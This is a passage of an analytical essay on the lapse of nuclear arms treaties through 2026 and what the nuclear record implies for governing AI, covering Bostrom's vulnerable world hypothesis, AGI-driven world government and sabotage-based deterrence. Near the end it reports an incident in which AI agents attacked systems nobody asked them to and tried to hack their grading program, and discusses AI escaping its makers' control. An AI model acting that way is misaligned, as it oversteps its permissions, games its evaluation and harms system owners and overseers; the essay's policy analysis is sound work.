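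Gorbachev is probably the best evidence for Lewis-Jones's argument. Deudney argues that one-worldist ideas, the belief that nuclear weapons have given humanity a single fate, helped to bring about the treaties at the end of the Cold War. Reagan had opposed nuclear weapons as far back as the Los Angeles peace movement of the 1940s. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's adviser, had discussed arms control with Western physicists at the Pugwash conferences. Under Gorbachev, official Soviet doctrine began to replace the interests of the working class with those of the human species. Within a few years, the Soviet Union had changed both its idea of itself and its weapons policy. But this precedent is awkward for a theory built on checks and balances, because Gorbachev often made his concessions without consulting the experts who might have stopped him.

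## 2002 to 2026: what happened as the treaties lapsed

At the start of 2002, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I limited what the United States and Russia could build. By February 2026, no treaty limited how many nuclear weapons either country could have. This change is an unplanned test of the explanations for why the nuclear powers have not fought.

If fear of retaliation kept the peace, we would expect the peace to outlast the treaties, because the United States and Russia both still have second-strike forces. If mutual restraint mattered, we would expect both countries to start building what the treaties had forbidden, and the danger to grow as each learns less about the other. If American protection and pressure kept allies from getting the bomb, we would expect allies who doubt that protection to start seeking nuclear weapons of their own.

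All three predictions could come true together. The one about allies depends on how much they trust the United States and has little to do with treaties between Washington and Moscow. That trust changed in the same years for other reasons.

### The slow effects of leaving the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required. He wanted to defend the whole country against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea, and the treaty did not allow a nationwide defense. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which had never come into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

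No arms race followed for many years. Three weeks before the American exit, Bush and Putin had signed a short treaty to cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The American stockpile fell from about 10,500 warheads in 2002 to 3,700 at the start of 2026. The missile defence Bush wanted also turned out small, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, while Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads.

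Russia's response came in March 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons and described them as an answer to American missile defence. They included Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around the defences, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that no missile interceptor could stop. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that, after several catastrophic failures with Burevestnik, Russia tested it in October 2025 over a claimed 14,000 kilometres, and launched a submarine for Poseidon the next month.

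Russia might have built these weapons anyway, and Putin had an obvious reason to blame the Americans. But if his explanation is even partly true, sixteen years passed between the withdrawal and the first public sign of its effects, and someone looking for them in 2010 would have concluded there were none.

American plans have grown too. President Trump wants a partly space-based missile shield called Golden Dome, which would cost an estimated $1.2 trillion according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the 1980s, Congress used the ABM Treaty to stop Reagan from testing weapons for a similar shield. Members of Congress who oppose Golden Dome can object to its price, but they have no such treaty to invoke.

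### The return of the banned missiles

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and after five more years of argument the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Putin apparently wanted nothing from the United States enough to give up the missile, whereas Gorbachev had wanted a new arms treaty enough to tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar in the earlier dispute.

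Both countries have since deployed land-based missiles of the kind the treaty banned. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher to the Philippines that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The missile can carry at least six warheads, nuclear or conventional, and Russia has so far used conventional ones. Russia also appears to have stationed some of these missiles in Belarus.

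This is good evidence that mutual restraint had mattered. Under the treaty, the two countries did without such weapons for about a quarter of a century, and within five years of its end both were deploying them again. But by the American account, Russia was already cheating while the treaty was in force. When relations between two countries get worse, they may both start building weapons and stop keeping treaties. The treaty's end would then be a result of worsening relations, not the cause of the new deployments, much as Colin Gray would have predicted.

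### The end of New START

That left New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in all. The two governments exchanged data twice a year. They also inspected each other's bases until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, and the visits never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty but said it would respect the limits. It had last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed.

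The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year while they negotiated. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports Moscow's complaint that Washington never replied. Daryl Kimball writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that Trump turned the offer down, and that his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

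The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls this the first time since 1972 without a treaty limit on long-range nuclear weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, disagrees, as Jeffrey Lewis explains in a podcast with Aaron Stein (Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*). She points out that there was an earlier gap, because the first SALT agreement expired and the second never came into force, although the ABM Treaty was still in effect. For eight years after Reagan broke the SALT limits in 1986, no treaty in force capped long-range weapons. Yet by the end of that time both arsenals were shrinking because the Cold War was over, so politics seems to have mattered more than the legal limit.

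On the day New START expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had discussed continuing to observe the treaty's limits. Lewis and Stein describe the reported deal as a six-month handshake agreement between Trump's envoys and the Russians. According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither president had approved it, and American officials later denied any informal agreement.

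Even a real handshake agreement would have been worth much less than the treaty, because without a treaty each government decides for itself which weapons count. Lewis objects that numerical limits mean little without inspections or agreed definitions. He thinks, for example, that the Oreshnik missiles in Belarus violated New START, because Russia treats the Oreshnik as either an intercontinental or an intermediate missile, whichever suits it.

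By late September there were still no talks. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have begun "yesterday". Washington insisted on including China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Moscow replied that Britain and France should then join as well. The Arms Control Association reports no negotiations as of December.

DeCamp found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is mildly encouraging, but extra deployments would be hard to detect. Each American missile submarine has 24 launch tubes, and the navy disabled four of them to comply with New START. Lewis believes the navy could easily restore them. Doing so on 14 submarines would add 56 missiles and, at four warheads each, 224 warheads, and no Russian inspector could check whether this had happened.

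### The arsenals in 2026

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, a month before New START expired. The military stockpile includes warheads in storage but not those waiting to be dismantled.

| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Change in stockpile since January 2025 | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 0 | 5,042 |
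| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | +91 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | +20 | 620 |
| Six other countries | 412 | 1,025 | +20 | 1,105 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | +131 | 12,187 |

The growth is less alarming than it looks, because most of the Russian increase reflects a reassessment of how many short-range weapons Russia already had. China, India and North Korea together added about 40 warheads, and none of them had ever accepted a treaty limit on its arsenal. The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. SIPRI expects the total to start rising soon, because dismantlement is slowing and deployment of new weapons is accelerating.

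China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States, although it will probably still have far fewer warheads in 2030. The absence of treaty limits on China does not by itself explain the expansion, because China was equally unbound for the half-century in which it kept fewer than 300 warheads, and it began expanding while New START was in force. Its government evidently changed its mind about how many weapons it needed. The expansion has weakened the case for limits between Russia and the United States, since people in Washington who want to deploy more warheads now point to China.

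The United States and Russia could quickly expand their deployed nuclear forces without building new warheads. The United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads deployed and 1,830 in storage, so loading the stored ones would roughly double its deployed force. Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage, enough to increase its deployed force by 45 per cent.

The loss of information about nuclear arsenals is clearer than any growth in their size. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has about 1,596 warheads on ballistic missiles, slightly more than New START's limit of 1,550 for missiles and bombers together. The estimate is uncertain and does not follow the treaty's counting rules, so it does not show that Russia broke its promise. While the inspections continued, American officers could go to a Russian base, choose a missile and count its warheads. Britain announced in 2021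 that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile, and France did the same in March 2026.

The danger also depends on how quickly governments would have to decide. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China used to store its warheads apart from its missiles, but American officials believe it is building a system to launch its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. They say its satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre three or four minutes later. In Deudney's terms, China is shortening its fuse. It may well be doing so to help deter an attack by making retaliation more certain, but a false alarm in Beijing would also be more dangerous than it used to be.

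### War among nuclear powers

The United States and Russia have not fought each other, even though the Ukraine war has given them many chances to. Since 2022 Washington has sent Ukraine weapons that have killed large numbers of Russian soldiers, and Putin has repeatedly mentioned his nuclear weapons to keep Western forces out. President Biden said in March 2022 that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war, and he sent no troops, though no treaty prevented him from doing so. Fear of such a war explains his choice well, and it probably helps explain why Russia has not attacked the NATO bases that the weapons pass through.

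The record fits less well with Waltz's broader claim that nuclear weapons make their owners careful. According to SIPRI (2026), the number of armed conflicts between states doubled from three in 2024 to six in 2025. Nuclear-armed states took part in at least four of the six, and both sides had nuclear weapons in the conflict between India and Pakistan. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. The two governments then took steps to avoid escalation, and the war stayed small, as the Kargil war had in 1999.

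Nuclear weapons also did not stop Ukraine, which has had none since the 1990s, from attacking Russia's nuclear forces. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed several of Russia's long-range bombers, leaving about 60 of a fleet of 67. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and most of its deterrent is on missiles, which the drones did not hit. A similar attack on Russia's missile submarines would have been much more dangerous, because Russia relies on them to retaliate after a first strike.

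The largest nuclear powers have avoided direct war with each other, both with and without treaties, so the narrow form of the prediction from fear has held so far. The treaties' end is still weak evidence about whether fear was enough, because the worst crisis between Washington and Moscow in recent years began in 2022, while New START was in force.

### Iran and the treaty it stayed in

The lapse of the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement had a quicker and clearer effect. Iran had promised the United States and five other powers that it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for a power reactor, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept within the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching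 to 60 per cent, most of the way to the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs.

This is the strongest recent evidence that an agreement can restrain a government. Iran had kept specific limits under inspection, and it abandoned them step by step after the United States withdrew. Verdier's cartel model also fits, because the agreement offered Iran relief from sanctions as a reward and Iran stopped complying after the United States ended that relief.

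On 12 June 2025 the board of the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and another nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. After the strikes the inspectors could no longer account for the uranium. War broke out again in 2026. According to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), the United States and Iran were in a frozen conflict by November, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

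The attacks show that strong countries can still use force to control a weaker country's nuclear programme. But they were less like government than the disarmament of Iraq in 1991, when the Security Council gave the orders and inspectors knew where the uranium was and removed it. In 2025 two nuclear-armed states, one of which, Israel, had never joined the NPT, acted on their own judgement, and they destroyed buildings but lost track of the uranium.

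Other governments may conclude from this that nuclear weapons would protect them better than NPT membership. North Korea left the treaty, built about 60 warheads, and has not been bombed, whereas Iran stayed in, admitted inspectors to its declared sites, and was attacked. The comparison is not quite fair, because Iran had enriched uranium far beyond its civilian needs and obstructed some inspections, but a government that feared an attack would still prefer North Korea's position.

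The dispute continued in New York at the NPT review conference, which the treaty's members hold about every five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping this, but Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. On 22 May, after four weeks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

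It was the third conference in a row to fail. Viet called this disastrous for the regime, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called it another blow to the bargain between countries with and without the bomb. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three broke down over a single regional issue and argues that such conferences should not focus on these issues. The treaty survived the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, which also ended without an agreed document, and its legal obligations do not depend on these documents. Members leaving would be a better sign of collapse, and so far only North Korea has announced that it was leaving.

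### Allies looking for cover

In March 2025 Trump said he might not defend NATO members that spent too little on their armed forces. Within days Friedrich Merz, Germany's incoming chancellor, said he wanted to talk with France and Britain about sharing nuclear weapons. President Macron of France agreed to open a debate about protecting other European countries with French nuclear weapons.

According to Kristensen and Korda, Britain and France declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. In December their officials held the first meeting of a joint nuclear steering group, and France let British officials watch an exercise by its nuclear bombers. In January 2026 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that Sweden had begun talking to both countries about nuclear cooperation. In March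 Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that several more European countries were interested.

This fits the prediction that allies who doubt their protector will look elsewhere, but they are mostly looking for another protector. Germany has not started a weapons programme, and it renounced nuclear weapons again in a 1990 treaty on its reunification. Poland has asked to host American nuclear bombs rather than build its own. Britain is buying 12 American aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, so in one respect it is becoming more dependent on the United States.

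A French guarantee would have the same weakness as the American one. If Germans doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Hamburg, they might also doubt that a French president would sacrifice Paris. France is closer and would suffer more from a Russian victory in Germany, which makes its promise somewhat easier to believe. But France has a stockpile of 290 warheads against Russia's 4,400, and French voters could elect a president who withdraws the offer.

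South Korea has come closer to seeking its own bomb. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that the country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea got worse. Polls have repeatedly found that about 70 per cent of South Koreans would support this. In April 2023 President Biden promised to consult South Korea about nuclear planning and to send missile submarines to visit, and Yoon repeated his country's commitment to the NPT. Extended deterrence worked much as it had in the 1970s, with the protector offering more reassurance after its ally hinted at building a bomb.

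Trump's threats differ from Kennedy's and Carter's because he has threatened to leave allies over money. In Gerzhoy's theory, an ally can keep its protector by giving up the bomb, but that would not address Trump's complaint or keep the Americans there. Both Gerzhoy and his critic Lanoszka should expect Trump's threats to increase allies' interest in nuclear weapons.

Something similar may be happening in the Middle East. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement in September 2025. The Pakistani defence minister suggested that it made Pakistan's nuclear capabilities available to the Saudis, but he also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". The United States used promises of protection to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. If Pakistan does protect Saudi Arabia, it will be offering the same kind of guarantee, having built its own bomb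 despite American efforts to stop it.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In the last point, the leaders repeated an older statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

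The declaration has no timetable, no limits on weapons and no body to carry out the dialogue. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump had talked at the meeting about reducing the number of nuclear weapons, but Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) notes that the joint commitment covered only risks and proliferation.

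Kimball thinks the declaration is useful but far too little. In 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had already said the same about nuclear war and added that they wanted a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also talked regularly about nuclear matters since 2010 without producing any arms control. He proposes that the five freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

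A vague declaration can still lead to a treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev first issued the sentence about nuclear war in November 1985, at a Geneva summit that produced no arms treaty, and they signed the INF Treaty two years later. But their negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva since March, while the leaders in Shenzhen had no negotiations to encourage. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said only that officials would continue to coordinate.

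The third point of the declaration, which reveals more about government, says that state consent and the immunity of officials are of "paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023. Croucher concludes that the three men agree on little except that none of them should answer to anyone. They also agreed that no more countries should get the bomb. Together these two positions describe an order in which the strongest states accept rules only by consent and cooperate to restrict everyone else, as Washington and Moscow did over the Kalahari shafts in 1977. It is unclear whether they can still cooperate that well, because Russia and China have been much friendlier to Iran than the United States has.

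### How long a real test would take

New START expired ten months ago. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 1 per cent a year before it expired and has been 3 per cent a year since. The chance of getting through those ten months without a nuclear war would have been about 97.5 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent if the risk had stayed at 1 per cent. So the absence of a nuclear war in 2026 is almost no evidence about whether the treaty made the world safer. It would take about 34 years without a nuclear war for the evidence to favour the lower risk over the higher by two to one.

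The size of the arsenals should provide an answer sooner, but governments build nuclear weapons slowly even when they are in a hurry. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over budget. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed most of its flight tests. If both arsenals are still the same size as now in 2030, the cause may be poor work by contractors rather than restraint. The quickest way to expand is to load stored warheads onto existing missiles, and this has become the hardest change for outsiders to detect.

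More time would also not remove the difficulty of telling what caused any buildup. The treaties ended while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, China was building missile silos and Trump was quarrelling with his allies. Any of these could make governments want more nuclear weapons. Separating their effects from the effect of losing the treaties would take a period when treaties lapsed but relations stayed good. The nearest example is the years after 2002, when arsenals kept falling. This suggests that friendly governments can do without some limits, but it doesn't show whether hostile ones can.

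The prediction about allies may be the first that events clearly confirm or refute. A member of the NPT that wants to build a bomb legally must first announce its withdrawal, and one that builds in secret has to evade the IAEA's inspectors. No American ally has yet announced its withdrawal.

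## 2019 to 2026: what the nuclear record implies for control of AI

People who want a single authority over AI appeal to the history of nuclear weapons, and so do people who think rival states can restrain each other. They disagree partly about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons, which are very hard to build and leave the victim able to retaliate, or a worse kind of weapon that has never existed.

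### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two hypothetical bombs worse than the real ones. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that it could not uninvent the technology afterwards.

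Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every dangerous crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would wreck civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

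In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. At that rate, if 100 million people knew the method, there would be at least 100 attackers. If police had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, they would still have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one. A single missed attacker could destroy a city or, if the weapon were a virus, might kill billions of people. Bostrom concludes that a world like this would need policing that stops nearly every attacker in advance. He imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for suspicious behaviour.

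In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, only large states have nuclear weapons, but submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Neither side can count on being able to retaliate, so each has a reason to attack first. More domestic police would not help, because the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom's answer is a global institution that could forbid every state to have nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary. The institution might keep some nuclear weapons itself in case a state rebuilt its own. Baruch's team debated that idea in August 1946 but did not settle it. Bostrom names AI as one of the technologies that might create this kind of danger.

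Bostrom is more cautious than many people who cite him. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also admits that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

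The nuclear record cannot refute Bostrom, because he imagines bombs without the conditions that made real ones manageable, namely that bomb material is hard to make and submarines are hard to find. For the same reason, anyone who uses his examples to argue for an AI sovereign still has to show that AI is like the bombs he imagines.

### From a need for world government to a way of getting one

Some recent writers make the argument with fewer qualifications. CWPS (2025), a November 2025 essay on the blog of the Center for War/Peace Studies, argues for world government because of the gap between technological dangers and humanity's control over them. Its claim that humanity has never increased its control over the threats to its survival is too strong. By Bostrom's figures the superpowers' arsenals peaked at some 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the whole world had about 12,200 at the start of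 2026.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, discusses how a world government might arise, whether or not the world needs one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people can. The note argues that whoever builds AGI first will decide whose instructions it follows. If AGI then improves itself very quickly, its owner might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The AGI project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had set out to create one.

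Forethought treats this as a possibility to prepare for. It recommends that a coalition of democratic governments run the first AGI project, because a private project would by default answer to its chief executive or its largest shareholders. Members would have fixed, weighted votes, and the arrangement would expire after some years so that governments could negotiate a better one. Non-members would get large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty.

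The assurances are the weak point, because a project able to disarm everyone could break its promises without punishment. They would be credible only until the project succeeded. Countries outside the project would be in roughly Stalin's position in 1946, when he expected an atomic authority to mean American rule. Forethought recognises that excluded countries might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project. This reluctance is understandable, but it leaves China with less reason to wait peacefully for the result.

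### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rival states to restrain each other without a ruler. It starts, as Hobbes would, from a world in which no central authority protects states. A state that built superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, might dominate the others, or lose control of the AI and endanger everybody. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could corrupt the AI's training by hacking, or bomb the data centres.

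They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would try for dominance because it would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. To keep this stable, states would tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happened inside them. Alongside deterrence, states would track advanced AI chips to keep them from terrorists, much as governments track uranium.

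The two kinds of deterrence differ in how much they punish. Suppose dominance is worth *G* to a state, and its rival has a probability *q* of detecting the attempt in time and stopping it, at a cost of *S* to the state. The attempt is worth making if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qS*, which means *q* < *G* / (*G* + *S*).

Deterrence by sabotage needs much better intelligence than nuclear deterrence did. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 100. A 50 per cent chance of detection is then enough to deter it. If the punishment is sabotage, the state loses only some data centres and a year of work. If that is a loss of 10, the chance of detection has to be above 91 per cent. A state can also try again after sabotage, but not after a nuclear war.

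In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise says the theory depends on whether states can detect and deter one another's attempts. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives reasons to doubt that they can. In 1949 American and British weather planes carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not believe it. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence, so rivals might disagree for months about whether somebody had built it. They may then wait too long for certainty, or act on suspicion and bomb an ordinary data centre.

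States also have to be willing to carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and it did not attack the Soviet programme during its own four-year monopoly. The strikes that did happen, such as those on Iran in 2025, hit countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a Chinese attack on data centres in Texas would hit a country with 3,700 warheads. Covert hacking is less dangerous and so a more credible threat, but it does less lasting damage. A trained AI model is also a computer file, which is much easier to copy and hide than the uranium that inspectors lost track of after the strikes on Iran.

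Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, but the evidence for this is poor. According to a reader's comment on a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the writer Robert Wright has pointed out that a rational adversary of the United States should already have begun its sabotage, and the commenter sees no sign of any. Successful deterrence could also explain the lack of sabotage, but only if companies were holding back, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that several projects to build superintelligence are under way. The threat of sabotage is therefore not yet a deterrent, though it could become one if governments began to take superintelligence as seriously as they take missiles.

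### Four readings of the nuclear record

The implications of the nuclear record for AI depend on whether the nuclear order was anarchic or partly governed, and on whether its peace was robust or lucky. The table lists the implications of each combination.

| | The peace was robust | The peace was lucky |
|---|---|---|
| **The order was anarchy** | Rivals can restrain a terrible technology with no ruler, if attacking is plainly self-defeating | Rivals with no ruler ran a risk that would eventually have ended in war, and AI adds to it |
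| **The order was partial government** | Treaties, inspections and control over weaker states are enough, and AI needs something similar | Treaties, inspections and control over weaker states were not enough, and AI needs more |

If the nuclear peace was robust under anarchy, it is a direct counterexample to the Leviathan argument and the worst result for it. But that robustness would have come from both superpowers' second-strike forces, so a defender of anarchy has to find a comparable deterrent for AI. The main candidate so far is sabotage, which is a weaker threat.

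If the nuclear peace was anarchic and depended on luck, the Leviathan argument is much stronger. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and uncontrolled AI adds a separate risk of catastrophe of the same size. The chance of getting through 77 years without either would be about 21 per cent, compared with 46 per cent with the nuclear risk alone. Still, this favours a sovereign only if the sovereign is safer. A world state with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny would replace one risk of catastrophe with another. We can't estimate that chance from the Cold War, because there was no world state to observe.

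If partial government kept a robust peace, AI probably does not need a single authority either, and governments should copy what worked: inspectors, limits on the strongest states, and tighter rules for everyone else. But the NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the ABM Treaty 27 years after. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If he is right, governments will have less than 23 years to agree on similar controls for AI.

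The right lesson from the nuclear record depends on where the danger came from. If the world had partial government and still needed luck to keep the peace, that seems to be the strongest argument for a world state, since a good deal of government was apparently not enough. But the Cuban missile crisis happened before treaties limited either arsenal, and someone who thinks the worst moments came where there were no rules would want more rules of the same kind. If the danger came instead from rival commanders having thousands of warheads, more inspectors would not remove it.

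The nuclear order can be described as anarchy for the strongest states and partial world government for the rest. South Korea had to cancel its plutonium plant in the 1970s, but no authority could have made the United States cancel any of its nuclear projects. Control of AI could be divided in the same way. Washington and Beijing might bargain as equals while jointly deciding which chips other countries may buy.

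### A monopoly, a world state or mutual restraint

People who call for central control of AI may mean different arrangements. One is a monopoly, in which a single company or state has the most powerful AI and nobody else can stop it. Another is a world state, which would govern AI developers along with everyone else. Under mutual restraint, the kind of order Deudney calls negarchy, several parties would keep their AI, but each could stop the others from misusing theirs.

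The only nuclear monopoly, held by the United States, lasted four years. An AI monopoly might last longer if its owner could use the AI to stop rivals from catching up. Such a monopoly would end the race, but the owner could still lose control of the AI, and nobody would be left to check the owner.

A world state would have the same technical problem, though perhaps more time to solve it. No world state has ever existed, so the record shows only how the attempt to create a limited version failed in 1946. There is more evidence about mutual restraint. The treaties made both superpowers destroy missiles they could have kept, but they left each side able to use its remaining weapons, and they eventually lapsed.

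Bostrom's argument fits more than one of these. He defines strong global governance as reliable cooperation between states even when they have strong incentives to cheat, and a sufficiently dependable system of mutual restraint would meet that definition. But he also writes of an institution able to impose its will on any nation, which would have to be something like a world state. Craig and Deudney disagree about whether anything less could be reliable enough for nuclear weapons, and the question is just as open for AI. Accepting Bostrom's hypothesis in full therefore does not commit a person to a Leviathan, still less to a monopoly for whichever company or country develops advanced AI first.

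### Accidents that nobody can deter

Fear of retaliation restrains people who are deciding whether to attack, but it does much less to restrain an AI that acts against its makers' wishes. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. There was no enemy government to threaten with retaliation. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

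The Modern War Institute makes the same distinction. Nuclear security is mostly about controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit the people who built it. The closest nuclear parallel is an accident, such as the near-launch of the B-59's torpedo. The threat of retaliation did not prevent that incident, but coded locks and hotlines can make such accidents less likely without a world government.

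Rivalry can still make people accept risks of accident they would otherwise avoid. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

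The same reasoning applies to two AI developers whose projects each have a separate 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2 per cent. If one stops, the chance is 1 per cent, but the developer that stopped has lost the race. If both stop, it is zero. Each developer may reasonably think that stopping alone gives up too much to reduce the risk by one percentage point, although both would prefer that neither went ahead.

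Sabotage has an advantage over retaliation here, because a government that thinks its rival's project is reckless can try to wreck it beforehand, even if the rival believes it is safe. But this works only against projects that outsiders can recognise as reckless, and the agents in Amodei's example were doing a test that their makers presumably thought was routine.

### Counting chips

The superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 because they could count each other's silos by satellite. AI has no silos to count, but it needs very large numbers of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to uranium, which states had to secure before they could control the spread of the bomb. They want governments to reliably track every high-end chip by checking shipments, keeping inventories and building a location signal into the chips.

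Chips are probably the best thing to count. They are physical, expensive and hard to manufacture, and the most advanced ones come largely from Taiwan. But even a small error in the count can be dangerous. If a country has 10 million chips and its records are wrong by 1 per cent, 100,000 could be missing, about as many as one of the largest training clusters used in 2024. The IAEA has the same problem with plutonium. With chips, the problem gets worse if better methods let developers do more with fewer of them.

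An inspector who knows where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for. The same data centre can train a medical model one week and a hacking model the next. Barnard and colleagues rejected ordinary inspection of atomic plants in 1946 for much the same reason. Applied to AI, their solution would be an international authority that owned the largest data centres, so that any other data centre of that size would be a violation whatever its purpose. Inspectors could check compliance with this rule more easily than with a promise about software, but no government currently proposes going that far.

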